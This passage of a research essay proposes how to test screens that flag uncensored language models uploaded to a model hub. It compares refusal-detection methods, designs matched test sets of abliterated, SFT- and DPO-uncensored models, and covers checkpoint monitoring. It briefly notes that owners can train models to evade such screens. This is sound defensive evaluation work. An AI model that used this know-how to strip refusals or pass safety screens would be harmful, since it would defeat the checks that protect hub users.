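The Gemma result isn't strong evidence for phrase matching, because Llama Guard 3 is designed to detect harmful content. A polite refusal of a harmless question contains nothing harmful, so Llama Guard 3 could easily miss it.

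When phrase matching misses a refusal, it counts the response as compliance. For a hub, this error would make safe fine-tunes look uncensored, but it would not hide uncensored ones. It might also have inflated some of Messenger's compliance rates, perhaps including the surprisingly high rate for Meta's original. It is unlikely to explain DarkIdol's 97 per cent, since the maker's own test gave a similar result.

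A judge model costs more to run than phrase matching, but a hub could save money by using phrase matching only to find clear refusals and having the judge read the rest. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, 93 per cent of the responses that phrase matching identified as refusals were refusals.

### Holding out methods as well as model families

Hurtado's test on held-out model families is a good check of whether a screen calibrated on Llama and Gemma works on Qwen. It provides little evidence about whether a screen calibrated on abliterated models can detect models uncensored by fine-tuning, because the same uncensoring methods can appear in both the calibration and the test models.

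A stricter test would hold out the uncensoring method as well as the model family. To measure recall on Qwen models uncensored by SFT, for example, researchers would set the cutoff without using any Qwen models or any models uncensored by SFT. They would repeat this for every combination of family and method and publish each recall separately, so that a hub could weight the results by the mix of models it receives.

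Comparing recall on SFT models with and without some of them in the calibration set would also help explain poor results. If recall starts low but rises when they are included, with no increase in false positives, the screen was already detecting the signal and only the cutoff was wrong. If recall stays low, the screen isn't measuring anything that SFT reliably changes, and more calibration won't fix it.

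### A matched test set

Public models are a natural place to start, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) provides a useful template. It compared public derivatives of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the official chat versions. The derivatives included SFT, DPO and abliterated models, as well as models adapted to tasks such as coding. All the models received the same held-out prompts, and three judges decided each label by majority vote.

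Their results show why a model's name isn't enough to label it. The Llama derivative listed as abliterated scored 1.9 points lower on safety than the chat version, a smaller drop than the 3.1 points for a coding model. One called Aegis-SFT-DPO scored 14.2 points lower, but its scores for safety, cyber misuse and general ability were all close to those of the pretrained base model. Its makers may have started from the base, which never had the chat version's refusals, so the low safety score may not mean that SFT and DPO removed safety training.

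Researchers can avoid this problem by making the test models themselves. They would start from one official chat model and produce each version below.

| Version | How to make it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Abliterated | A standard edit of the weights | Recall on the method that the screens detect best |
| Uncensored by SFT | Training on answers to harmful requests | Recall on SFT |
| Uncensored by DPO | The same requests, with the same answers preferred to refusals | Recall on DPO |
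| Benign SFT | As many examples and training steps as the uncensored SFT version, on ordinary tasks | False positives from SFT |
| Benign DPO | As many pairs and steps as the uncensored DPO version, on ordinary preferences | False positives from DPO |
| Safety-hardened | Further training to refuse | False positives from added refusal |

The benign and uncensored versions need the same amount of training because longer runs may rotate the refusal direction more, whatever their purpose. Otherwise, a screen could appear to detect uncensoring when it had only detected a longer run. The three uncensored versions should also comply with harmful requests at about the same rate, so that a difference in recall reflects the uncensoring method rather than how thoroughly it worked.

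Every version of a model needs a behavioural label, including those fine-tuned on benign data. Heimann and Jacob trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, and its refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 95.5 to 81.0 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8 per cent after the same training, but only 49.6 per cent after training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. If a screen flagged the Alpaca version, calling that a false positive would be misleading. It would be better to report each model's change in refusal rate and how the screen's score varied with it.

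Twenty original models from at least four families would be a sensible minimum. If a screen detected 18 of the 20 abliterated versions and 7 of the 20 SFT versions, the 95 per cent intervals for recall would be 68 to 99 per cent and 15 to 59 per cent. These intervals don't overlap, so the test could detect a difference as large as the one assumed at the start of this section. Detecting a smaller difference would require more models.

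Six versions of each would make 120 models to train or edit, label and screen. Half would be deliberately uncensored, so the researchers should keep those weights private, as Hurtado did. They should also test a separate group of public models, because models made in one laboratory will be more alike than the ones people upload.

An owner who knows how a screen works can train a model to pass it, so even a well-designed test would measure recall only on models whose owners aren't trying to evade the screen.

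### Checking an upload and checking one's own training

A model hub usually has one chance to assess an upload before other people start using it. It may not know the parent model or the training method, and the uploader may have reason to mislead it. A developer checking its own training runs has a much easier job because it always has the starting checkpoint as a reference and knows whether the run used SFT or DPO. The relevant recall is then the screen's recall for that method, not an average across methods.

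The developer is also mostly looking for accidents, such as the loss of refusals in the Alpaca version of Llama. It can calibrate the screen on its own earlier runs, which show how much a score normally moves when training leaves refusals intact. And it can track the score across checkpoints instead of relying on a single cutoff. Messenger designed AMS with this kind of use in mind. The program returns a different code for each result, so an automated build can stop when a model fails.

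With a false positive rate of 0.11, 20 independent checks of a sound model would have a 90 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. Checks on successive checkpoints aren't independent, so the real chance is probably lower, but a developer should still set a stricter cutoff or wait for a change to persist.

Repeated screening does much less to prevent misses. If a screen missed each uncensored checkpoint independently with probability 0.67, it would almost never miss 20 in a row. But a screen that doesn't respond to the training method will probably miss all 20 for the same reason.

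AMS takes less than a minute, so a developer could run it on every saved checkpoint and send the model the 20 harmful requests whenever the score changes. The developer should also send them at regular intervals and at the end of training, because SFT or DPO could remove refusals without changing the score.
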